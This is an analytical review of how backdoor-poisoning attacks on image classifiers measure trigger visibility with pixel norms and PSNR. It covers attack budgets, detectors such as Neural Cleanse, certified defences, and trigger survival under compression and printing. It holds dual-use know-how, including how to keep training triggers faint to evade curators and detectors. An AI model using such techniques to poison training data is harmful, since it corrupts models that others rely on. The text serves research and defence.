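That image may matter most, because a curator who finds one strange picture may start looking for others. The effect of a warp also varies between pictures, changing almost nothing in a clear sky but a lot along the bars of a fence. Averaging is especially misleading for L-infinity, which readers may take as a guarantee that no value changes by more than the stated amount. *Lilith* reports an average L-infinity of 0.1057, about 27 grey levels, but individual images may exceed it.

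If a paper reports both the average L2 and the average MSE, a reader can calculate the standard deviation of the L2 across images. The average MSE multiplied by $n$ is the average squared L2, and subtracting the square of the average L2 gives the variance. For the Tiny-ImageNet patch measured by Tajalli and colleagues, the variance is 12,288 × 0.00223 − 4.99² ≈ 2.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.6 around an average of 4.99. The warp has nearly the same spread. In either case, an image with an L2 of 6.6 would be only one standard deviation above the average. A reader can assess the worst image only if the paper also reports the maximum or a high percentile.

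## Why attack papers use L1 and L2 as measures of visibility

Norms are much easier to obtain than the reactions of human inspectors, though they are easy to miscalculate and misread. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that researchers use L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity because human perception is hard to measure.

### Practical advantages

A computer can calculate the L2 norms of thousands of poisoned images in seconds, while measuring what people notice requires a study. To find out how large a change had to be before people noticed it, Sen and colleagues paid 68 people $5 each for about half an hour's work, then excluded 26 of them for failing attention checks. The study covered ten kinds of change to three photographs. An attack paper that tries several triggers at several strengths on several datasets would need many such studies.

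Norms also make results comparable, because two laboratories that follow the same conventions get the same norm from the same pair of images, while two groups of volunteers may disagree about how visible the change is. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) notes that researchers can reproducibly compare attacks and models by fixing a norm limit and measuring success within it.

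An optimiser can use a norm directly because its derivatives are easy to calculate. The squared L2 norm is a sum of squared changes, so its derivative with respect to any one change $\delta_i$ is $2\delta_i$. At every step, the optimiser can calculate how much the norm would fall if it shrank the change to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and weigh that against how much the attack would weaken. Human volunteers can't provide these derivatives. According to the 2018 survey, the amount of computation required and the difficulty of obtaining gradients limited the use of one alternative, SSIM, a similarity score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

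Finally, a norm lets attackers treat visibility as a number they can adjust. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who trains the model with several candidate triggers and keeps the one with the smallest norm among those that work, using the norm as "a surrogate for perceptibility". They chose the norm of their own chessboard trigger this way. They added the trigger to 1,000 pictures of cars, labelled the pictures as trucks, and trained a network on them, repeating this at L2 norms from 0.01 to 0.5. The attack success rate rose with the norm, and they chose 0.2, where it was 95.9%. For a second trigger, which alters four randomly chosen values, they chose 0.6, with a success rate of 99.3%.

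L1 and L2 are sensible measures of visibility when comparing different strengths of the same pattern. If an attacker makes the chessboard stronger, every altered value moves further from the original until it reaches the limit of its range. All the norms except L0 rise together, and the trigger is unlikely to become less visible.

Comparing two patterns is harder. At an L2 norm of 0.6, the chessboard would change 1,536 values by about 4 grey levels each, while the other trigger changes four values by about 77 each. Xiang and colleagues judged the four-value trigger visible on careful inspection at 0.6 and the chessboard invisible at 0.2, but we can't tell from the norms alone which would be easier to see if both were at 0.6. They wrote in a footnote that there was "no strong preference" among norms.

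### A habit from research on adversarial examples

Backdoor researchers took norms from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker alters at test time to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Szegedy and colleagues first described such examples in image classifiers. According to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they searched for the misclassified image closest to the original in L2 distance.

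Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for L-infinity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that a good classifier's output shouldn't change under a perturbation whose entries are all smaller than one grey level, because image files don't record changes that small.

They then explained why a classifier might not. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ pixel values by a weight $w_i$ and adding the results. An attacker who shifts every value by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score, increases the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity norm of the change is $\epsilon$, however large $n$ is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting each by one grey level, or 1/255 of the range, increases the score by $3{,}072m/255 \approx 12m$. Moving twelve values of average weight across the full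 range would have the same effect.

This argument concerns what a classifier should ignore, and it doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the image. A norm can serve that purpose without closely matching human sight, as long as the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity limit of 0.25, or 64 grey levels, on handwritten digits, and justified it by pointing out that people can still read the digits. That justification isn't enough for a backdoor paper that claims visual stealthiness, because a curator may read a digit easily and still notice that something is wrong with it.

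Carlini and Wagner cited earlier work suggesting that norms are reasonable approximations of perceptual distance, but cautioned that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". They used L0, L2 and L-infinity because most existing papers had used one of the three, and left the search for a better measure to others.

Researchers also disagreed about which norm came closest to human perception. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that L-infinity gives the same size to a change in the top left pixel as to an equal change in every pixel. It suggests L1 or L2 instead, because the number of altered pixels also matters to a human observer, but says the choice matters little in practice.

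Sen and colleagues later surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks to see how they justified their choice of measure. They found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. Of these, 20% assumed that norms match human perception well, 50% used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. By this count, none of the 27 offered evidence of a match. Sen and colleagues don't list the papers or say how they chose them, so the percentages are best treated as rough. The survey also covers the parent field of adversarial attacks rather than backdoor research.

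*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) sorts papers from 2014 to 2020 by the norms they used, and lists very few under L1 compared with L2 and L-infinity. Its table doesn't include the reasons for each choice. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found that researchers still regularly default to L1, L2 or L-infinity without investigating the choice. They also say that the limit set on the norm is often arbitrary, and that researchers typically justify it by showing a few example images.

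In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) questions the whole convention. Borji sees no point in assuming that an attacker's changes must be invisible, since nobody can check every image that a large system processes. This objection is weaker for a backdoor attack on a small dataset that a curator does inspect.

### What each norm favours

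The choice of norm affects what the trigger looks like, because an attacker with a fixed budget will distribute the pixel changes to have the most effect. Suppose the same simple classifier has only three pixel values, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the attacker wants to raise its score as much as possible.

Under an L1 limit, a unit of change counts the same in any value, so the attacker changes only the first value until it reaches the end of its range, then moves to the second. Under an L2 limit, the best changes are proportional to the weights, 3 : 2 : 1. Under an L-infinity limit, only the largest change counts, so the attacker changes all three values by the maximum.

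L2 spreads the changes out because the same increase adds more to the penalty when a change is already large. Raising a change from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared norm, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11. In L1, both steps add 0.1. In L-infinity, only the largest change counts. When Li and colleagues optimised triggers with an L-infinity penalty, it acted on only one entry at a time, so the search kept oscillating between two poor solutions.

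An L1 limit encourages concentrated changes but doesn't require them. Shirian and colleagues tested how much L1 attacks depend on concentration by also capping the change to any single value. They attacked unaltered models, with an L1 budget of 4 for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. That is enough to move four values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by a third of a grey level.

In tests of 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, some cap of 32 grey levels or less always preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, and the median was 97%. In one case the cap was 2 grey levels and the success rate rose slightly, from 97.4% to 98.3%. A tighter limit can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the search must have found a better one. Across the 18 combinations, the caps typically reduced the largest change by 80%, while the effective number of altered values, (L1/L2)², nearly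 tripled. A reader who knows only the L1 budget therefore can't tell whether the attack altered a few pixels drastically or many faintly.

L1 and L2 may not be the best choices even for controlling the shape of a perturbation. Duhme and colleagues tried values of $p$ between 1 and 2 on nine networks and four datasets, looking for perturbations that were both sparse (most of the change in few values) and smooth (little difference between neighbouring pixels). A $p$ of 1.3 to 1.5 usually gave the best compromise. They scored sparsity and smoothness by formula, so the result doesn't show that people would find these perturbations harder to see.

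### Whether a small norm guarantees invisibility

Li and colleagues write that people will have difficulty perceiving their optimised trigger because the norm "guarantees the noise to be small". There is a sound mathematical argument behind this. For any perturbation,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1$$

The first inequality holds because the sum under the root in L2 includes the square of the largest change, and the other terms are never negative. The second holds because L1 adds up absolute values, so its square equals the sum of the squared changes plus products that are never negative. A limit on L1 or L2 therefore also limits the largest change to any value.

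If L2 is below 1/255, or about 0.0039, no value moves by a full grey level. Such a trigger would certainly be invisible, but among saved images only the clean one meets this limit, because any change that survives rounding makes L2 at least 1/255.

A weaker requirement would allow every value to move by one grey level. Carlini and Wagner fooled an image classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, and called such changes "impossible to detect visually". On a CIFAR-10 image, moving all 3,072 values by one grey level gives an L2 norm of √3,072 / 255 ≈ 0.217. But an L2 limit of 0.217 also allows the attacker to move a single value by 55 grey levels. To rule that out, the attacker would have to limit L-infinity as well.

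The gap between the two extremes is larger at the budgets that papers actually use:

| L2 limit on a CIFAR-10 image | Most concentrated change allowed | Same limit spread evenly over all values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | one value by 1 grey level | 0.02 grey levels |
| 0.2 | one value by 51 grey levels | 0.9 grey levels |
| 1 | one value from 0 to 1 | 4.6 grey levels |
| 5 | 25 values from 0 to 1 | 23 grey levels |
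| 10 | 100 values from 0 to 1 | 46 grey levels |

The chessboard pattern's L2 norm of 0.2 is about 51 times the limit below which the norm alone guarantees that no pixel value changes by a full grey level. If the pattern is invisible, that is because Xiang and colleagues spread the change evenly, which a limit on the L2 norm doesn't require.

Li and colleagues used L2 limits from 1 to 10, and described perturbations with an L2 below 5 as extremely small and difficult for people to perceive. The *BadNets*-style patch that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 has an L2 of 2.84, so it would also count as difficult to perceive, although Li and colleagues set out to improve on this kind of trigger. Their own triggers may well be harder to see than the patch, but an L2 below 5 doesn't show that they are.

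The gap is wider in larger images. In a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels, an L2 of 1 spread evenly over every value changes each by less than half a grey level, which rounding would erase. With the same L2, the attacker could instead change a single value from 0 to 1.

An L-infinity limit does better here because it restricts every value directly. A limit of one grey level is a convincing guarantee that a change will be hard to see, but researchers commonly allow much more, and then visibility depends on the pattern again. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which tests attacks on models that answer questions about images, ten participants each looked at 40 altered pictures from four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16 grey levels. Asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, they picked 84% of the pictures from one attack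 but only about 30% from each of two others. The attacks clearly weren't equally hard to see, even though they shared a limit. Since everyone had to pick half the pictures, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them in practice.

Some researchers no longer treat an L-infinity limit as evidence of invisibility. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing software that detects AI-generated images, contains perturbations with limits of 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. It explicitly avoids calling them imperceptible, arguing that an L-infinity limit alone doesn't measure how much a perturbation distorts an image.

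### Why defenders use norms too

Software that looks for backdoors also often uses norms, but for a different reason. A defender who has the trained model but not the poisoned images can search for a small change that sends many clean images to the same wrong label. Such a change usually has to be large in a clean model, but a much smaller one may be enough in a backdoored model because the trigger already provides a shortcut.

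Neural Cleanse was the first detector to work this way, according to Nguyen and Tran. For each possible target label, it searches for a pattern and a mask that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). According to Xiang and colleagues, it penalises the L1 norm of the mask, then flags the model if the mask for one label is abnormally small.

The penalty uses the L1 norm of the mask, not of the perturbation. A solid 3 × 3 patch has a mask with an L1 norm of 9, regardless of its colour or the pixels beneath it. A pattern blended over a whole CIFAR-10 image at a ratio of 0.2 has a mask with an L1 norm of about 205. The penalty therefore steers the search towards small patches and away from faint patterns that cover the whole image.

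Xiang and colleagues instead measured the perturbation itself, usually with L2. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to pair a true class with a wrong one. For each pair, they adjusted a single perturbation, starting from zero, until it made the model mislabel at least 80% of the clean images from the true class as the wrong one. They then tested whether the smallest of the 90 perturbations was too small to be a coincidence.

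They tested this on 25 networks with each kind of backdoor and 25 clean ones. Using L2, they detected 92% of the backdoors with the four-value trigger, 92% of those with the chessboard on pictures of cars only, and all of those with the chessboard on pictures from all nine other classes. They wrongly flagged none of the clean networks. Using L1, they detected all the backdoors with the four-value trigger, and the other results were unchanged. The standard version of Neural Cleanse detected 36%, 16% and 100% of the three kinds respectively, and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean networks. It is designed for triggers that work on every class, which explains much of its low detection rate when the attacker poisoned only cars.

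The detector compares perturbations within one model and only has to find one that is unusually small for that model. It doesn't need a norm that matches human sight to do this, so its success with L1 and L2 isn't evidence that either norm measures visibility. A stronger trigger won't necessarily help an attacker escape detection. Xiang and colleagues found that when the trigger had a large norm, a much weaker perturbation with some of the same features could still activate the backdoor.

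The choice of norm affects which triggers a defender prepares for. Nguyen and Tran argue that existing defences assumed patch triggers, and they chose a warp partly to break that assumption. Neural Cleanse still detected their first networks, which had learned small pixel-level traces instead of the warp. Nguyen and Tran evaded it by adding randomly warped images with correct labels to the training data, so that only the chosen warp activated the backdoor.

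Certified defences depend on norms even more heavily. These defences prove that no trigger below a stated norm can change the model's answer on a given image. The proof must specify exactly which triggers it covers, and "triggers that a person would miss" isn't an exact category. One approach trains many copies of a model on images with random Gaussian noise added and takes a majority vote. This noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the L2 norm is the only measure of trigger size the proof needs.

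If the norm matched what people can see, a certified defence could cover faint triggers and a human inspector could catch the rest. Suppose a defence could certify images against changes with an L2 of up to 2. On CIFAR-10, the warp that Tajalli and colleagues measured has an average L2 of 1.42 and would usually fall within the certificate, while the patch, at 2.84, would usually be left to the inspector. On Tiny-ImageNet, the warp averages 4.94 and would usually fall outside the certificate, but Nguyen and Tran designed it so that an inspector would miss it too.

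## How attacks are held to a budget, and what a small budget costs them

A norm published with an attack may be a limit the attacker set in advance, which covers every image the trigger might be added to, or a size someone measured afterwards on the test images alone. Attackers set limits in several ways, some of which allow larger changes to the image than the published number suggests.

### Fixed masks and hard caps

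The simplest way to keep an attack within a budget is to choose the perturbation by hand. Liao and colleagues used a faint grid that raises one pixel in every 2 × 2 square by a fixed amount, such as 6 or 10 grey levels. If the grid changes all three colour channels, it alters 768 of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 image. At 10 grey levels, its L-infinity norm is 0.039 and its L2 norm is √768 × 10/255 ≈ 1.09.

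Their other perturbation, which they compute using a classifier, needs a cap. An algorithm builds it from many small changes and, after each one, trims any entry that exceeds the cap. This limits L-infinity strictly but L2 only loosely. With a cap of 6 grey levels, L2 can reach √3,072 × 6/255 ≈ 1.30, more than the grid's 1.09 at 10 grey levels. Liao and colleagues compared these two strengths because they worked about equally well. The computed perturbation is clearly fainter by L-infinity but may be larger by L2.

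Saha and colleagues also cap the change to every value at 8, 16 or 32 grey levels, usually 16. The cap guarantees a minimum PSNR, which occurs when every value changes by the full amount. This minimum is about 30 dB for a cap of 8, 24 dB for 16 and 18 dB for 32.

The worst case is realistic when an optimiser designs the perturbation, because leaving part of the cap unused gains little. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L-infinity norm of 16 grey levels for the training trigger of Narcissus on CIFAR-10. If every value moved by 16 grey levels, L2 would be 3.48. They measured 3.43, so nearly the whole image moves by almost the full amount. A cap of 16 is best read as a change of about that size everywhere, unless the paper also gives a much smaller L2.

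### Penalties and floors

Li and colleagues put the norm into the quantity that the optimiser tries to make small. With the symbols changed to fit those used above, their objective is

$$a\,\|A(v) - c\,A(v_0)\|_2 + \lambda\,\|v\|_p$$

Here $v$ is the trigger, $v_0$ is the random noise the search starts from, and $A$ is the activation of a chosen neuron inside the network. The first term is small when the trigger excites that neuron $c$ times as strongly as the starting noise did, and the second is small when the trigger is small. The two terms conflict because exciting the neuron more takes a larger trigger. The weights $a$ and $\lambda$ control how much each term matters.

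A penalty alone doesn't cap the norm, which can still grow if the first term falls by more than the penalty rises, so a reader who knows $\lambda$ still doesn't know how large the trigger is. Li and colleagues therefore stop the search once the norm has fallen to a chosen threshold, which ranged from 1 to 10 for L2 and from 1 to 5 for L0. They describe the choice as a trade-off, since a lower threshold makes the trigger less visible but the backdoor harder to plant.

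Their L-infinity figures are harder to follow. They list thresholds from 0.11 to 0.15, but report that the search got stuck below 0.6, so they plot success rates only for norms above 0.6. They support the claim of invisibility with similarity scores computed at a norm of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.1 is about 26 grey levels and 0.6 is 153. Perhaps the scale changed between experiments, but as printed, the similarity scores and the success rates are for different triggers.

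Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, set a floor on PSNR instead. They train a network to produce 1,000 triggers, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training objective includes the penalty

$$\max(0,\; p - \text{PSNR})$$

where $p$ is the floor. The penalty is zero once PSNR reaches $p$, so the network gains nothing by making a trigger fainter than that. Below the floor, each missing decibel adds 1 to the penalty, and the network may accept this if the attack improves enough. In practice, the floors held on average. With floors of 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 dB, the average PSNR was 26.4, 28.7, 30.0, 32.4 and 34.1 dB. An average that sits exactly on the floor, as it does at 30 dB, means either that all the images are at the floor or that some are below it.

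Setting a minimum PSNR is equivalent to setting a maximum L2 norm. Lin and colleagues use images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, for which 30 dB corresponds to an L2 of about 12.3. If the change is spread evenly, each value shifts by about 8 grey levels. The same minimum also permits a 7 × 7 white square on a black background, which changes 147 values from 0 to 1 and has an L2 of 12.1. Lin and colleagues argue that their network tends to spread the change out, which may be true, but a minimum PSNR doesn't guarantee it.

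They chose 30 dB as their main setting because most earlier invisible attacks had fallen between 26 and 34 dB.

### Limits that come from the method itself

Some triggers can't exceed a certain size because of how they work. Li and colleagues hide text in an image by replacing the lowest-order bit of each pixel value with one bit of the message. This changes a value by at most one grey level, and about half the values stay the same because the bit already matches.

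The limit depends on the length of the message, though. Each character takes eight bits, so the 3,072 lowest-order bits of a 32 × 32 colour image hold 384 characters. Li and colleagues mostly used a text of 500 characters. The rest of the message goes into the second-lowest bit, which is worth two grey levels, so some values can change by three. They allow messages to fill up to four bits per value, which raises the limit to 15 grey levels. An attack described as "least significant bit" can therefore change values by more than one grey level, depending on how many bits the message fills.

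BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in the picture, has a similar built-in limit. If the permitted levels are 10 grey levels apart, rounding to the nearest one changes no value by more than 5. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L-infinity norm of 5 grey levels on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. The norm is the same on all three datasets, as expected if the limit depends on the spacing of the levels and not on the pictures.

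Other attackers train a second network to draw the trigger. LIRA, a 2021 attack by Doan, Lao and colleagues, does this to find the most effective trigger within a bound on the change. A cap is easy to build into such a network. If its last step squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies it by the cap, no value can move further than the cap on any image, including images the network has never seen. The perturbation can still differ from image to image, so the cap gives its maximum size but not its typical size.

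### Attacks without a single limit

Recent work has begun to vary the trigger's strength with the picture. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, attack models that answer questions about images. Their trigger is a faint texture over part of the picture, in a colour close to that area's average. They measure how busy each picture is by averaging the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Below a threshold, they use a weak texture with softened edges, and above it they use a stronger one, concentrated where the local differences are largest.

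An attacker can make a trigger stronger in pictures with busy backgrounds, assuming that these hide more. The trigger's norm then varies from picture to picture. Its maximum L-infinity norm over a whole dataset would come from the busiest pictures, where the attacker expects people to notice least, while an average would depend on how many plain and busy pictures the dataset contains. A paper on such an attack would have to report the norm separately for different kinds of picture.

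*A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) divides the change among several triggers. It applies a warp, a blended pattern and other transformations to the same image, each weaker than usual, on the theory that people notice one large abnormality more easily than several small ones. Limiting each component does not keep the total within the same limit, because when changes add, the norm of the total can be as large as the sum of the separate norms. Three components with an L2 norm of 1 each could produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3. The norm therefore describes what a person would see only if it measures the total change in the finished image.

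### What a smaller change costs in attack success

Making the same trigger pattern fainter usually weakens the attack, as Xiang and colleagues found with their chessboard pattern. Vu and colleagues divided the strength of three kinds of trigger (a warp, a blend and a sharpening filter) by larger and larger factors. Success fell for all three, steeply once the trigger was very weak. Lin and colleagues found that their attack still worked well at 28 dB, where they call the trigger "minimally visible", but succeeded less often at 32 and 34 dB.

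How much success an attack loses under a small budget depends on the kind of pattern. Liao and colleagues varied the largest change to any pixel from 4 to 10 grey levels. Success rose roughly linearly for the perturbation computed with a classifier but fluctuated without a clear trend for the grid. They suggest that strengthening the computed perturbation moves the image closer to the target class, whereas the grid has no particular relation to that class, so a stronger grid isn't necessarily easier to learn.

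How much a small budget lowers the success rate also depends on the images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every L2 norm they tried gave a success rate above 90% on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs the rate exceeded 80% only when L2 was above 9. On handwritten digits, Liao and colleagues achieved almost 100% success with 10 poisoned training images and a grid of one grey level. They attribute this to the digits' plain backgrounds. Success with a tiny trigger on digits is therefore weak evidence that an equally tiny one would work on photographs.

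A better-designed trigger can outperform a more visible one. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with Univ, an earlier attack on all 1,000 classes that blends a visible pattern into the picture at about 19 dB. With only two poisoned images per class, Univ succeeded 0.4% of the time, while their much fainter triggers succeeded 72.0% of the time. With eight or more per class, the two attacks performed about equally well.

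### Paying with more poisoned images

The Univ comparison also shows that an attacker can make up for a weak trigger by poisoning more images. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that BppAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 69.5% at 2%. Their results on two other datasets allow a comparison between triggers at the same two rates:

| Trigger | Tiny-ImageNet PSNR | Success at 5% | Success at 0.3% | Imagenette PSNR | Success at 5% | Success at 0.3% |
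|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 26.5 dB | 100.0% | 94.0% | 26.0 dB | 100% | 86.7% |
| Blended pattern | 20.9 dB | 99.4% | 84.2% | 20.0 dB | 98.9% | 73.5% |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 26.6 dB | 99.9% | 87.9% | 33.3 dB | 97.2% | 61.0% |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 40.6 dB | 98.4% | 4.7% | 40.6 dB | 73.6% | 1.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the faintest trigger does nearly as well as the others at a 5% poisoning rate, but at 0.3% it almost completely fails, while the patch still works. The trigger and its PSNR are the same at both rates, so PSNR alone can't show whether the attack works.

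In the table, larger changes don't always bring more success. The blended pattern makes the largest change of the four by PSNR, yet it does worse than the patch at 0.3% on both datasets. BppAttack also reached 88.0% at 0.3% on CIFAR-100, with the same PSNR as elsewhere.

Whether a faint trigger works also depends on which network the victim trains. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack's success rate was 99.8% against ResNet18 and 59.5% against VGG16, both convolutional networks, but 3.5% against a small vision transformer. The visible patch reached 100% on all three.

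In Li and colleagues' experiments, networks took longer to learn a hidden-text trigger when the text was shorter. With 200 characters hidden in each poisoned CIFAR-10 image, the network needed 300 passes through the training data before it settled, compared with 11 passes for 600 characters. On handwritten digits, hidden text took 20 passes and a visible four-pixel pattern took 5, at the same poisoning rate and with similar success. A network trained only briefly might never learn the fainter trigger. The dataset mattered here too, since the attacker had to poison 4% of the source class on CIFAR-10 but 22% on traffic signs to get above 95% success.

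As the poisoning rate rises, an attack's success rate can jump suddenly or fall. Fu and colleagues studied a backdoored model that teaches a second model by scoring the second model's own answers. With one pair of models, the attack success rate was zero when up to 7.5% of the teaching images carried the trigger, 72.8% at 10%, and 98.6% at 12.5%, so an evaluation at 5% would have found no backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues found that Adap-Patch, which deliberately weakens the link between trigger and target class to avoid detection, succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but only 30.1% at 5%.

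Because an attack's success depends on both the trigger and the poisoning rate, a paper should report the two together. The abstract of *IU* gives a success rate of "up to 91.3%" alongside poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but in the results, a poisoning rate of 0.16% gives 72.0% success. The 91.3% appears to belong to a poisoning rate of 0.62%, nearly four times as high. Lin and colleagues report how much three defences reduced the success rate of their 30 dB triggers, and at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, adding each reduction back to the remaining success rate gives 91.3%.

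### What theory predicts

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on the errors of a poisoned model. The bounds depend on the share of poisoned data, the distribution of the clean data, and the trigger's L2 norm and direction. A trigger's direction is the proportions in which it changes the different pixel values, regardless of its overall strength. A chessboard pattern and a slight brightening of the whole picture can have the same L2 norm but different directions. The bounds therefore allow two triggers with equal norms to differ in effectiveness, which fits the results above.

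*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simplified setting in which each class of clean data has a bell-shaped distribution and the classifier is linear or nearly linear. In this setting, the most effective trigger points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next are among the directions with little natural variation. This may help explain why a very faint chessboard trigger can work.

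In the same analysis, attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines. When the trigger in the training images is very strong, the model fits those images easily, so their loss is low and training does little to increase the model's reliance on the trigger. For example, suppose a model with a linear score must raise the score of poisoned training images by 10. If the trigger has a strength of 0.1, the model needs a weight of 100 on it, but if the strength is 0.5, a weight of 20 is enough. A test trigger of strength 0.1 would then raise the score by 10 in the first case and by only 2 in the second. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same general pattern, so it isn't safe to extend a curve of success against norm beyond the strengths tested.

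Theoretical results are less informative about attacks with very few poisoned images. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), some earlier bounds are tighter when the poisoned share is large, and loosen as the training set grows while the number of poisoned examples stays small and fixed. The paper proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero for any negative input. A single example gives a curator very little to find, but a person who looked at it might still notice the trigger.

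### Compression, blur and noise

Images rarely travel from attacker to model unchanged. Rounding to whole grey levels can already erase the faintest triggers, and ordinary processing does more.

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It stores the amounts of the finest patterns only roughly, or drops them, because people tend not to miss them. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) finds that many invisible triggers lie in the same fine detail, for much the same reason. Stronger compression therefore makes these backdoors substantially harder to plant.

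*Checkerboard* (2026) tests a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 whose default trigger alternates from pixel to pixel. JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the attack's success below 1% at every test-trigger strength tried. Removing a 2 × 2 block of the finest frequency components left success at 95.5% with a test trigger of 20 grey levels, but removing a block of 4 × 4 or more brought it below 4%. A coarser version of the pattern survived milder compression much better. *Checkerboard* concludes that such processing defeats a particular pattern but doesn't remove the underlying vulnerability.

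In Liao and colleagues' tests, blurring the test images reduced the success of the computed perturbation (6 grey levels) by 34.6% but barely affected the grid (10 grey levels). The grid only brightens pixels, by an average of 2.5 grey levels over each 2 × 2 square. Blurring smooths out the pattern but leaves this average brightening, which the network may have responded to. Random noise of up to 20 grey levels per pixel, two to three times the size of the triggers, had little effect on either trigger. Such noise is as likely to raise a value as to lower it, so much of it probably cancels out when a network combines hundreds of pixels.

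### Printing and photographing the image

A harsher test is to print the poisoned image and photograph the print. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with images of dogs and food in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. They compared existing triggers with their own. Their trigger is an ordinary object, such as a red flower or some nuts, that an image generator adds to the scene. The table gives attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 5%.

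| Trigger | Dogs, original file | Dogs, photographed print | Food, original file | Food, photographed print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 6.7% |
| Blended picture | 97.3% | 26.2% | 93.5% | 33.3% |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 91.3% | 9.5% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 99.6% | 76.2% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| Painted object | 95.7% | 97.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that invisible triggers are fragile because they are small, and that a trigger has to be fairly large to survive. The patch is a problem for this explanation, since it is plainly visible and did worst of all on the dogs. Their other explanation fits the patch better. When a trigger looks the same in every training image, the model learns to respond only to that exact appearance, which a print seen through a camera no longer matches. The image generator draws a slightly different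 flower each time, so the model learns to respond to the trigger despite some variation.

The warp's 76.2% calls for caution because the same model labelled only 33.3% of the clean photographed prints correctly, so it was making many mistakes anyway. The photographed tests were also small. The percentages fit about 42 pictures of dogs and 30 of food, so one picture shifts the result by two or three percentage points.

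Attackers who expect such processing have reason to make the trigger stronger. Vu and colleagues find the weakest version of each trigger that still succeeds at least 90% of the time, then strengthen it by two thirds so that it survives changes to the image. A norm chosen for a clean digital test may therefore be lower than an attacker would use in practice.

### When the training and test triggers differ

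An attacker can also keep the trigger faint in the training set, where a curator may look, and use a stronger one at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with their noise pattern. Three of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 have the same kind of gap:

| Attack | L-infinity, training | L-infinity, test | L2, training | L2, test | PSNR, training | PSNR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
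| Narcissus | 0.063 | 0.188 | 3.43 | 9.98 | 24.2 dB | 14.9 dB |
| Adap-Patch | 0.315 | 0.913 | 2.06 | 6.77 | 28.7 dB | 18.2 dB |
| Adap-Blend | 0.142 | 0.192 | 2.63 | 4.97 | 26.4 dB | 20.9 dB |

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend strengthen their triggers at test time in different ways. For Adap-Patch, (L1/L2)² estimates about 120 altered values in both training and testing, so the test trigger changes roughly the same number of values, but by about three times as much. For Adap-Blend, the estimate rises from about 1,100 values to 2,200, while the largest change (L-infinity) grows by only a third. The Adap-Blend test trigger therefore seems to cover about twice as much of the picture, and comparing only L-infinity would miss most of the difference.

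Saha and colleagues' method pairs a faint change in training with a visible patch at test time, and the two stages have almost nothing in common. They varied the cap on the training change and the size of the patch separately, using a two-class classifier that was about 98% accurate without the patch. On patched images, its accuracy was 46.0% with a cap of 8 grey levels, 43.7% with 16, and 42.2% with 32. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, but these differences are far smaller than the spread between experiments, about 15 points or more. Patch size had a much clearer effect. Accuracy on patched images was 63.0% with a patch 15 pixels wide, 43.7% with 30, and 11.8% with 60.

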